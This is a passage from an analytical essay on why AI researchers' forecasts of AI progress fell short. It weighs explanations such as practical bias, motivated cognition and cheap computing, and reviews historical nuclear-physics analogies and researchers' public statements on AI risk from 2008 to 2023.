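Yudkowsky also suspected that many confident statements about AGI didn't come from any model of progress. At a conference, he heard a panel of well-known researchers agree that AGI was very far off, though two of them stayed quiet. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, they hesitantly named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, "it" refers to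 the gap in "the cat couldn't get through the gap because it was too narrow", but to the cat if "narrow" is replaced with "fat". The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and a few months later a paper reported about 70%.

The silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. He had asked for the least impressive thing that AI would be unable to do, which requires knowing almost exactly where the limit will be. A runner can be certain that she won't finish a marathon in two and a half hours next year without knowing the slowest time she could rule out. The panellists could have been just as certain that AGI wasn't close. They also knew that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might set his company to work on whatever they named.

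### Whether hands-on researchers expect less

If practical bias made researchers too pessimistic, people who train models every day should predict later dates than outsiders who know as much about the results. The available comparisons conflict on whether they do.

The forecasting contests are evidence against practical bias, because AI experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, both in the 2022 tournament and in the later forecasts that Todd compared. But the superforecasters probably knew less about AI, which could have lowered their forecasts more than practical bias lowered the experts'.

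A comparison from the same year supports the bias explanation. In October 2022, the Metaculus crowd expected a strong form of general AI in 2040, whereas the researchers in that summer's AI Impacts survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2060. People who forecast AI on Metaculus presumably follow the subject closely, and most probably don't build models for a living, so they are closer to the informed outsiders that the test requires. But the Metaculus question sets a lower standard than HLMI, which means doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasters may also have chosen to forecast general AI because they think it is coming soon.

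In the 2016 survey, the dates researchers predicted did not vary with the length of their careers. The best example of the bias still comes from Steinhardt's group. At least one person they consulted thought their MATH problems were pointlessly hard, shortly before models began to solve them.

Yudkowsky's article also gives a reason to expect the opposite pattern. He argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, while everyone else judges by what they know. A researcher at the leading company struggles with her work like any other, but she also knows results that outsiders don't, like the forecaster in Steinhardt's contest who already knew GPT-4's score. Yudkowsky's account could therefore explain both late dates from most researchers and early dates from the few who know the most, which makes it more plausible but harder to test.

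### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied how engineers built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and how sure different people were that the missiles would hit their targets. The engineers who produced the measurements knew how much judgement had gone into them, and were fairly uncertain. Officials who were committed to the missiles but hadn't done the tests were more confident. People who were hostile to the programme or preferred another weapon, such as the bomber, were the most uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts fairly high, dips and rises again. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

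In AI, this would mean that researchers are less certain than the executives and investors who rely on their results. Their forecasts would differ more in width than in date. For example, a researcher might expect HLMI between 2030 and 2090 and an investor between 2055 and 2065, both centered on 2060. The trough could still make the field seem pessimistic if uncertain people tend to say nothing, or say "not soon" when pressed.

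MacKenzie's finding probably applies better to existing models than to timelines. Missile engineers and machine learning researchers have tested the systems they work on, so they know weaknesses that customers don't. Researchers have no such knowledge of a machine that will exist in 2045, because nobody has tested it.

The University College London survey is the main attempt to apply the idea to AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) says the results support the view that "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. The survey's figures don't really test this, because they compare researchers with the British public and not with committed users. The public was further from the technology but less positive about it, with 57% thinking AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared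 with 87% of researchers.

The figures on uncertainty are mixed too. When asked how companies should be allowed to use public text and images for training, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% in a separate survey of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. That may be the kind of caution MacKenzie meant, but seeing both risks and benefits doesn't necessarily mean being unsure about either.

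### Fear of looking foolish

After the AI winters, researchers had good reason not to promise too much. If this caution explains the surprise, they should have sounded more doubtful in public than they were in private, and those who had lived through a winter should have been the most careful.

Yudkowsky uses a psychology experiment to explain how such caution could spread even without any threat to funding. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. When alone, 75% of the students reacted, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. The students looked to the others in the room to judge whether there was an emergency, and the others seemed calm. Similarly, an AI researcher who suspects that AGI is near may keep quiet because her colleagues don't seem alarmed, while they keep quiet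 because she doesn't seem alarmed either.

Fear of embarrassment fits the public record well. Hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, and grant applicants avoided the term "AI". Researchers may also have given earlier dates in 2023 partly because that fear weakened after the open letters on AI safety.

But a researcher filling in a confidential questionnaire is more like the student alone in the room. Anyone who privately expected AGI soon could have said so in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and most respondents didn't. Language researchers who doubted scaling that year even greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in it. The 2016 survey found no effect of seniority either, though few of its respondents had been working long enough to remember an AI winter. They might have learned caution from their teachers, in which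 case it had become a sincere belief by the time anyone surveyed them.

### What researchers would prefer to believe

Motivated cognition could affect AI forecasts in two opposite ways. A researcher wants her work to succeed, which should make her expect results early. She also wants to think of herself as doing good, so she has a reason to believe that anything dangerous is far off. The explanation therefore predicts optimism about benefits and neglect of danger more clearly than it predicts late dates for AI progress.

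Researchers' views of AI's benefits and risks are consistent with that. Researchers are much more positive about AI than the public, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who worked for companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much. But people who think AI is beneficial are more likely to become AI researchers, and researchers may be positive because they know more about AI.

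Yudkowsky suggests a more direct check, which is to ask researchers who think it is too early to work on AI safety when it would stop being too early. He bases this on an example of Stuart Russell's. If astronomers discovered that aliens would land in thirty years, nobody would conclude that there was nothing to do yet, and anyone who did want to wait should at least have a schedule for what to start and when. A researcher who has no idea when work on AI safety should start probably hasn't thought about it very hard, perhaps because she finds the subject unpleasant or is just busy.

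Bengio recognises self-serving motives in himself and others, but his 2023 essay also explains how able researchers could disagree about risk without such motives. He compares them to machine learning models that fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions where there is no data. Suppose the scores for an ability are 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. Ana assumes that the score doubles every year. Ben fits the curve 1 + t/2 + t²/2, where t is the number of years since the first score. Both fit all three scores exactly, but ten years after the first one, Ana's formula gives 1,024 and Ben's gives 56.

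Late forecasts are therefore poor evidence of motivated cognition, since a researcher could have reached them by extrapolating from a different but reasonable curve. A researcher whose estimate changed when only her interests had changed would be better evidence. Hinton became alarmed the year he left Google, but GPT-4 also came out that year, so either could explain his alarm.

### Loyalty to a rival method

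Researchers who had spent their careers on another approach had a theory that predicted neural networks would fail, and a professional interest in believing it. If this was the main cause of the surprise, they should have been the most surprised, and believers in neural networks hardly surprised.

This explanation roughly fits 2012. AlexNet astonished people who worked on explicit models and reasoning, while LeCun treated it as proof of what he had been saying. The explanation fits much less well ten years later. By 2022 most machine learning researchers used neural networks, yet the next year's news led them to bring their forecast for HLMI forward by 13 years. Bengio had believed in neural networks since the 1980s, but ChatGPT's command of language still surprised him.

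Some researchers may still have felt a weaker form of loyalty, accepting neural networks but remaining committed to whatever they thought the networks lacked. Bengio had spent years on deliberate reasoning, and LeCun still thinks language models need something else. This would explain why some believers in neural networks doubted that larger ones would be enough, but it doesn't explain the doubts of those who weren't promoting an addition of their own.

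### Computing became cheap

Stubbornness only partly explains researchers' earlier loyalty to other methods, because those methods gave better results for a long time. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer who followed deep learning closely after AlexNet, offers an explanation of how this could mislead a whole field. When data and computers are limited, researchers can improve a program by building in what they already know about the problem. A general method that has to learn everything from examples then looks worse, even if it would gain far more from extra data.

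Suppose a program with built-in knowledge gets 30% of test questions wrong, and ten times as much data removes a tenth of its errors. A general network gets 60% wrong, but ten times as much data removes a third of its errors.

| Data | Built-in knowledge | General network |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
| 10 times | 27% | 40% |
| 100 times | 24% | 27% |
| 1,000 times | 22% | 18% |

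A laboratory with up to 100 times the original data would find that the network did worse in every test the laboratory could run. Someone who plotted both sets of results might notice how fast the network was improving, but would have to assume that the trend would continue beyond the data.

The network's supporters also had no cheap way to find out how to train it properly. gwern describes this as a catch-22, because researchers could have produced impressive results years earlier on existing supercomputers if they had known the right techniques, but they could discover those techniques only through many failed attempts, which nobody would fund on a supercomputer. Say the search takes 1,000 training runs and each costs $1 million in 1990. The total is $1 billion, which no government would have paid. If the price of computing halves every two years, by 2012 a run costs about $490 and the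 whole search less than $500,000, which a small university group could afford.

If this explanation is right, people who watched the price of computing should have been less surprised than people who watched the performance of programs. There is some support for this. gwern thinks events went much as Hans Moravec and the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had predicted, and Moravec had extrapolated hardware trends. But it is easy to find two successful forecasters afterwards. gwern admits that he too ignored neural networks, can't remember any graph from the time that should have changed his mind, and asks whether he and everyone else were wrong or "just unlucky".

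He goes further and argues that deep learning could not have succeeded decades earlier in any plausible history. If somebody had introduced backpropagation in the 1950s, there would have been almost nothing to run it on. He is probably right about the 1970s, since even Rosenblatt's former funder had thought the hardware too weak for a large perceptron. It is less certain that the breakthrough was impossible in, say, 2009, when ImageNet existed and Hinton's group was already using graphics processors for speech.

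Cheap computing best explains the surprise of 2012. It explains less of the surprise in 2022 and 2023, because by then companies had published measurements of how models improved with scale, which researchers could read even though they still couldn't afford to check them.

### Who joined the companies

People who expected AI to succeed had a reason to join the companies trying to build it. This self-selection could make the remaining researchers look more sceptical than the field as a whole, even if nobody changed their mind.

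Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers expect human-level AI soon. Fifteen of them join a few ambitious companies, along with five researchers who don't expect it soon. Then 75% of the company researchers expect it soon, compared with about 6% (five of 80) of those who stayed at universities. Someone who surveyed only the universities would conclude that hardly anyone expects human-level AI soon, though a fifth of the field does.

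The surveys seem to underrepresent company researchers. AI Impacts probably had too few of them in 2024, and 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Company leaders have also given earlier forecasts than other experts. However, they had seen unreleased models and had products to sell, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence they had before they took their jobs. A researcher might also join a company for the salary and become convinced by the models a year later.

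Not everyone who expected AGI left, either. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. The question gave no date or definition, and people answered it in 2024, when the idea had become much more familiar. Still, half of a mostly academic group thought AGI was inevitable, so believers don't seem to have abandoned the group. Company researchers were also slightly more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which is odd if companies mostly attract believers.

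Self-selection can explain why different groups had different expectations, but not why the sceptical group was wrong about so much, or why Hinton, who joined Google in 2013, still thought human-level AI was decades away.

### The charge of overconfidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, complained of the opposite problem in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022). They argued that deep learning researchers believe they can solve any new problem by collecting examples and training the usual kind of network on them. For decades, sceptics had told these researchers what neural networks couldn't do, and had often been wrong. So when somebody tells them that a network can't predict crime or job performance, they assume this is another outsider who will soon be proved wrong.

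Narayanan and Kapoor think such predictions differ in kind from recognising an image. A photograph of a cat contains nearly everything a program needs to find the cat, but a job application doesn't include the applicant's illness next spring or quarrel with a new manager, so a larger network can't find them there. They later softened the point in a note, saying that researchers don't really expect to predict the future accurately, but are surprised by how poor the results are and how hard it is to beat simple statistical methods.

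They also thought researchers underestimate how long it takes to turn a good laboratory result into a reliable product. Machine learning has had its greatest commercial success in advertising and recommendations, where a mistake does almost no harm. Researchers used to this will think a problem is solved when the benchmark score is high. In medicine or driving, a single failure can be catastrophic, and "the last 10% is 90% of the effort".

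This is also practical bias, except that the daily work is too forgiving instead of too frustrating. Yudkowsky was writing about what AI methods would eventually be able to do, and his description fits the people who underestimated scores on MATH. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about social prediction and professional work, and theirs fits Hinton's remark about radiologists and the early promises about driverless cars. The same researcher could make both mistakes, doubting that a program will ever write a proof but expecting one to replace nurses as soon as it passes a nursing exam.

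Narayanan and Kapoor were less convincing about AGI. They wrote that discussion of AGI had lost touch with reality, and dismissed the belief that it needed only more hardware. The scores that GPT-6 Astra later reached on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 make this look too hasty, although those gains didn't come from hardware alone. They also argued that Richard Sutton's case for general methods held only in narrow areas such as chess and particular language tasks. One reader objected, as a point against hype, that language as a whole is not narrow. But language models have since done well on so much of it that Sutton's argument seems to extend further than they allowed.

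### Fermi, Szilard and the 10%

Writers who think experts underestimate their own technology often cite nuclear physics. By January 1939, chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought since 1933 that one nuclear reaction might set off others in a chain and release enormous energy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard wanted physicists to keep such work secret from Nazi Germany.

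According to Szilard, he and his colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, which could split further nuclei and so make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

Every version of this story relies on Szilard's recollections, published nearly thirty years later in *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), so the number is what one of the parties remembered. Later versions are also neater. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, ends the exchange with "Fermi reconsidered," whereas Szilard remembered a difference of attitude that continued long afterwards.

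Fermi had good reasons to doubt that a chain reaction was possible. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on papers and interviews, reports that Fermi quickly saw what fission might mean and, by one account, estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium could make in Manhattan. He then decided that fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A chain reaction keeps going only if k = νp is at least 1, where ν is the number of neutrons per fission and p is the share of them that cause another fission. If k is 1.1, one fission becomes about 14,000 after 100 steps, but if k is 0.9, the reaction dies out. In January nobody had measured ν. By mid-March the Columbia physicists estimated that it was about two, so half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission, and a chain reaction looked barely possible. The true value is about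 2.5, which lowers the necessary share to 40%.

So Fermi made a rough estimate about a fact of nature and helped to measure it within weeks. Yudkowsky describes him as 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built a reactor that produced one. That figure follows from Fermi's 10% estimate, but 10% is a substantial chance to give something no one has seen. Yudkowsky also remembers Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. That would be a much better example of a timeline that was too long, but Yudkowsky admits he has lost the source.

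Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Bengio, who credits the point to the researcher Allan Dafoe, uses their disagreement to show that caution in science means not claiming more than you can show, while caution in making decisions means preparing for things that may never happen.

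The two men could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about secrecy. Suppose secrecy does 1 unit of harm to physics, a German bomb would do 1,000, and secrecy has a 5% chance of preventing the bomb if one is possible. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 units, so secrecy is worthwhile. If its chance of working is only 0.5%, the expected benefit is half a unit, so secrecy isn't worthwhile. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, and the French group that published its neutron results in March had similar doubts. Fermi also thought open publication was part of scientific morality, but he agreed to ask for a delay when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

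### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, is the other famous example. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who expected to get power from transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". Szilard thought of a chain reaction the same year.

Yudkowsky reads this as the irritation of a man whose work was laborious and who felt that the public thought it was easy. But Rutherford gave a different reason. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the report in *The Times*. He said that a reaction might release much more energy than the proton that caused it had supplied, but that on average one couldn't expect to gain any. He was talking about firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator, and most of the protons missed. Suppose a hit releases 30 times the energy of a proton, but only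 one proton in a million hits. The experimenter then spends the energy of a million protons to get back the energy of 30. Backreaction calls the remark perfectly reasonable in that context, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that it was true of single reactions. A chain reaction avoids the problem because each reaction causes the next.

Reports of his exact words also differ. Backreaction quotes him as saying "the atoms", which sounds like a claim about nuclear power in general. Today in Science History has "these atoms", which could mean only the ones in the experiments he had just described.

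Some historians doubt that Rutherford meant his remark. John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might one day release nuclear energy and played down the prospect to delay a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that he feared the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark isn't evidence of bias, since Rutherford didn't believe it. The theory is hard to test, however, because every denial Rutherford made can count as part of the deception. A Backreaction reader objected that most scientists are too ambitious to suppress a great discovery.

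The biographer David Wilson makes a weaker claim, that Rutherford did foresee practical uses. In his review *Lab Lib*, the molecular biologist Max Perutz accepts this and thinks Wilson has disproved the myth that Rutherford didn't. But the one piece of evidence Perutz describes is weak. In 1937 a student overheard Rutherford tell Bohr that if mass disappears, energy will appear. This shows that Rutherford understood where nuclear energy would come from, which he had never denied, but not whether he expected anyone to extract it.

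### What these examples leave out

People remember Fermi's and Rutherford's doubts because nuclear energy worked. The same history contains correct doubts, which rarely appear in essays about overcautious experts. When Szilard tried to interest British physicists in his chain reaction in the mid-1930s, they thought it was unworkable, and Weart notes that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. Szilard himself gave up in December 1938 and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, shortly before he heard about fission. The following spring, Bohr, Fermi and the French physicists thought an atomic bomb was many years away at best. Weart says they were entirely right about the kind of bomb they were imagining, which would have used tons of natural uranium. They hadn't considered separating out the rare form of uranium that makes a bomb practical.

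Yudkowsky's other example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. One reader of his article compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The person rolling should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1. Similarly, if a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years in every year until it arrives. Out of 100 such technologies, about four would arrive within two years, and inventors who had correctly estimated fifty years would look as mistaken as Wright did.

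The examples support Yudkowsky's more modest claim, that the best-informed person in a field can feel the same doubt when success is two years away as when it is fifty. But they can't show how often such doubt is wrong. Measuring that would require a list of technologies that experts had called distant, made before anyone knew which would work. The list would also include intelligent machines, because John Pierce doubted in 1961 that they were close.

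### The explanations compared

Several of these causes could have affected the same researcher, so the fit in each row is a judgement of how much of the surprise that cause explains.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Practical bias | Hands-on researchers give later dates than equally informed outsiders | Mixed. Experts were more hopeful than superforecasters, but less hopeful than the Metaculus crowd in 2022. Best supported by individual cases such as MATH and Bengio |
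| Certainty trough | Researchers are less certain than committed users | Largely untested for AI, and says little about dates |
| Caution after the AI winters | Researchers doubt more in public than in private | Good for published statements from the 1970s to the 1990s, poor for confidential answers in 2022 |
| Motivated cognition | Researchers expect benefits and neglect dangers | Fair for attitudes to risk, weak for late dates |
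| Loyalty to a rival method | Supporters of other methods are the most surprised | Good for 2012, poor for 2022 and 2023 |
| Cheap computing | People who follow hardware prices are less surprised than people who follow results | Good for 2012, partial after the scaling laws appeared in 2020 |
| Self-selection | Company researchers expect success sooner than academics | Fair for differences between groups, but doesn't explain why the sceptics were wrong |
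| Overconfidence (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Forecasts of social prediction and real-world use come too early | Good for radiology and driverless cars, poor for benchmark scores |

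## How expectations shaped public statements on risk and timelines

Before ChatGPT, AI researchers who dismissed warnings about dangerous machines usually said that such machines were too far off to worry about. They seldom claimed to know how to control one. Their advice not to worry yet rested on a belief about when the machines would arrive, and a distant date alone can't justify that advice.

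### From a distant date to no concern

People will be ready for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in time only if the years they wait before preparing, plus the years preparation takes, add up to no more than the years until HLMI arrives. Suppose that in 2015 Ana gives HLMI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, 15% within 40 years and 40% by 2100. If preparation takes 20 years and starts at once, it has a 5% chance of finishing too late. If everyone waits 20 years to start, that chance rises to 15%, even though Ana thinks HLMI probably won't arrive this century.

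A distant date makes the problem less urgent, but it justifies doing nothing only if preparation is quick and the warning is reliable. If preparation takes only two years and Ana can count on five years' warning, she loses nothing by waiting. She might even prefer to wait, because researchers in 2035 will know more about the machines they have to control, and work done too early may be wasted. But researchers who had just been surprised by AlexNet had little reason to count on a warning.

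Some people who expected HLMI late still wanted research on its risks to start early. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of this research wrote that they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted the research to begin anyway because they thought it would probably take several decades, as with managing climate change. They may have been wrong about how long preparation would take, but they gave an estimate, which people who recommended waiting rarely did.

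### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, asked a group of prominent AI researchers to think about the long-term effects of their work. The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later spoke out against alarm about AI. The group met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which it chose partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

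Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion like the one Good had described, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman also explained why AI lacked the urgency of the biologists' meeting in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium, after a rush of discoveries, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing".

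The panel did want more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and Horvitz and Selman expected such work to show more clearly how likely one was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. If the idea was still too vague for anyone to estimate its probability, the field's slow progress probably explains much of the panel's comfort.

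Later events fit this reading. About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that it had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. By then, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. Selman attributed the change mainly to machines finally starting to see and hear, and gave no new argument about intelligence explosions. He remarked that the field hadn't predicted the advance in neural networks behind this progress.

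### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave a memorable version of the argument that the dangers of AI were too distant to work on. In early 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, he said in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

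Ng gave two reasons for thinking the problem was distant. He said that "for those of us shipping AI technology" there was no realistic path from current software to software that turned evil. He also thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, but they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

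The point about translation is specific and checkable, and it shows that the programs learned inefficiently. It doesn't show that they would stay worse than people, since an inefficient learner can catch up with enough data and computing power. The remark about shipping technology is closer to practical bias. When Ng was asked about AI's potential to wipe out humanity, he described the software he was writing at the time.

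The comparison with Mars also assumes that the problem would build up slowly. Colonists would take generations to fill a planet and would notice the crowding long before it became a disaster. In 2015, several companies, including DeepMind, were trying to build general AI, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

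Ng's actual position was milder than his slogan. In December 2015 he spoke at a symposium at the NIPS conference. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reported that he had moved the overpopulation to Alpha Centauri, but also that he thought someone should work on long-term safety. It just wasn't his cup of tea. He told a San Francisco conference the following March that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one, according to Fortune (2016). (He had already been on the AAAI's.)

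At NIPS Ng also argued that even superforecasters can't predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that anyone completely uncertain about what happens after five years can't rule out general AI in 20. The same reply applies to Ng's earlier claim that dangerous AI is hundreds of years away, which nobody could know if prediction fails beyond five years.

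At the same symposium, Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended research on how to interrupt an AI system safely, how to contain it and how to keep its goals stable. Legg agreed with Ng that the danger wasn't imminent, and he thought the press exaggerated how near it was. But he disagreed with Ng about whether to start work, and thought the research problems needed more thought and money.

### Stanford's forecast for 2030

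After the AAAI panel, Horvitz designed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project meant to assess the field about every five years for at least a century. A panel of 17, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, published the first assessment in September 2016. Five of the 17, including Stone and Etzioni, had also been on the AAAI panel, so the agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

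*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Its study panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future. But it also wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This is a much stronger claim because it has no time limit. The panel was asked to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city over the next 15 years. A study of traffic, schools and hospitals up to 2030 could give grounds for calling a threat distant, but it could hardly show that superhuman machines were probably impossible.

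The panel warned that if people approached AI mainly with fear, they would make mistakes that slowed its development or drove it underground, and so hold back work on safety. It also called poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation "a tragic mistake". Two years later, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) repeated that warning. Barbara Grosz, who had chaired the committee that oversaw the study, wrote with Stone that specialised AI was the focus of much research and business, while a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction".

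They had a good reason for stressing the difference. In 2018, driving a car and folding laundry needed different algorithms and years of separate work, but people who see a program drive a car tend to assume that a similar one could fold laundry. The correction was useful to anyone about to buy such a program, but it stopped being a good guide to future progress about two years later, with GPT-3.

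The 2016 panel dismissed the general-purpose machines that the field had set out to build, but it promised a great deal from the applications that people were then paying for. It expected driverless transport to be commonplace soon, and thought this would probably make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete by 2030.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey question to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, roughly a mind far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, including science and social skills, and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty replied.

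| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, in an article arguing that most experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. But he had asked them only when it would arrive. He reached his conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

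Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the same numbers were consistent with concern. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and was then counted among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom expected later dates than the surveys he cited, and had written that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that his headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

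They also pointed to the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, more than half of whom gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is weaker support than it sounds, because there were only 29 of them and "on balance bad" covers many outcomes much milder than extinction. But their main objection doesn't depend on these answers, because asking researchers only for a date can't show whether they expect danger.

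Dafoe and Russell also answered Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions often leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They compared this to telling engineers who study nuclear meltdowns that they had forgotten about cheap electricity.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He didn't withdraw his conclusion, and said he and his critics agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He had a point, since a reader who thought Bostrom was predicting imminent doom would have learned something from the poll.

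The large majority of fellows who answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question may well turn out to be right, even though many of the field's leading researchers are already alarmed. The 25 years end in 2041, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. Superintelligence, which Etzioni asked about, is a higher standard and could come later.

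### Who may speak about the risk

In 2014 and 2015 the most famous people warning about AI were Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of them was an AI researcher and turned to people who were, starting with Etzioni. He argued that the popular fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. That was reasonable, because a program can answer questions very well without pursuing any goal. The distinction is less reassuring now that companies build agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

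Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who had worked on language for decades, gave a lecture called *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* at Gresham College in London in May 2019. He said the first thing to ask about a frightening article on AI is whether its author knows anything about the technology, and possibly whether the author has hands-on experience of it (Wilks, 2019). Without that, he said, the author may be no better a prophet than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne. He contrasted Bostrom with Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later warned people about it. Weizenbaum, Wilks said, "at least" had "built it first".

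Wilks accepted that philosophers could criticise the methods of AI, as Hubert Dreyfus had done, but he objected when they declared AI dangerous without examining what it could do. Bostrom had imagined giving the contents of the Library of Congress to Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and had called the result at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks replied that Watson understood none of the text it searched, relied on shallow techniques from the 1990s, and had won largely because it could press the buzzer faster than a person.

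But readers can judge most of Wilks's other objections without knowing who made them, because they don't depend on experience of building anything. Bostrom had written that a machine's intelligence grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where O is the effort put into improving it and R is how strongly it resists improvement. Wilks called this decorative mathematics because neither quantity seemed usable in a calculation. He also asked why a superintelligent machine would keep its goals fixed, why there would be only one such machine, and why it might not revere its creators as people have revered their gods.

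Using hands-on experience to decide who deserves a hearing has the same weakness as practical bias, because such experience teaches people a lot about current programs and much less about later ones. This test would have favoured Arthur Samuel, who built the checkers program, over Norbert Wiener, who drew the better lesson about control from that program. After 2023 the test also stopped favouring the unconcerned, because Hinton and Bengio, who are worried, have as much hands-on experience as anyone. LeCun also passes the test, yet he puts the risk at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

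### Statements after ChatGPT

Hinton began to warn people about AI once he thought an existential crisis was closer. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had no real regrets about his research because "until very recently, I thought this existential crisis was a long way off" (TRT World).

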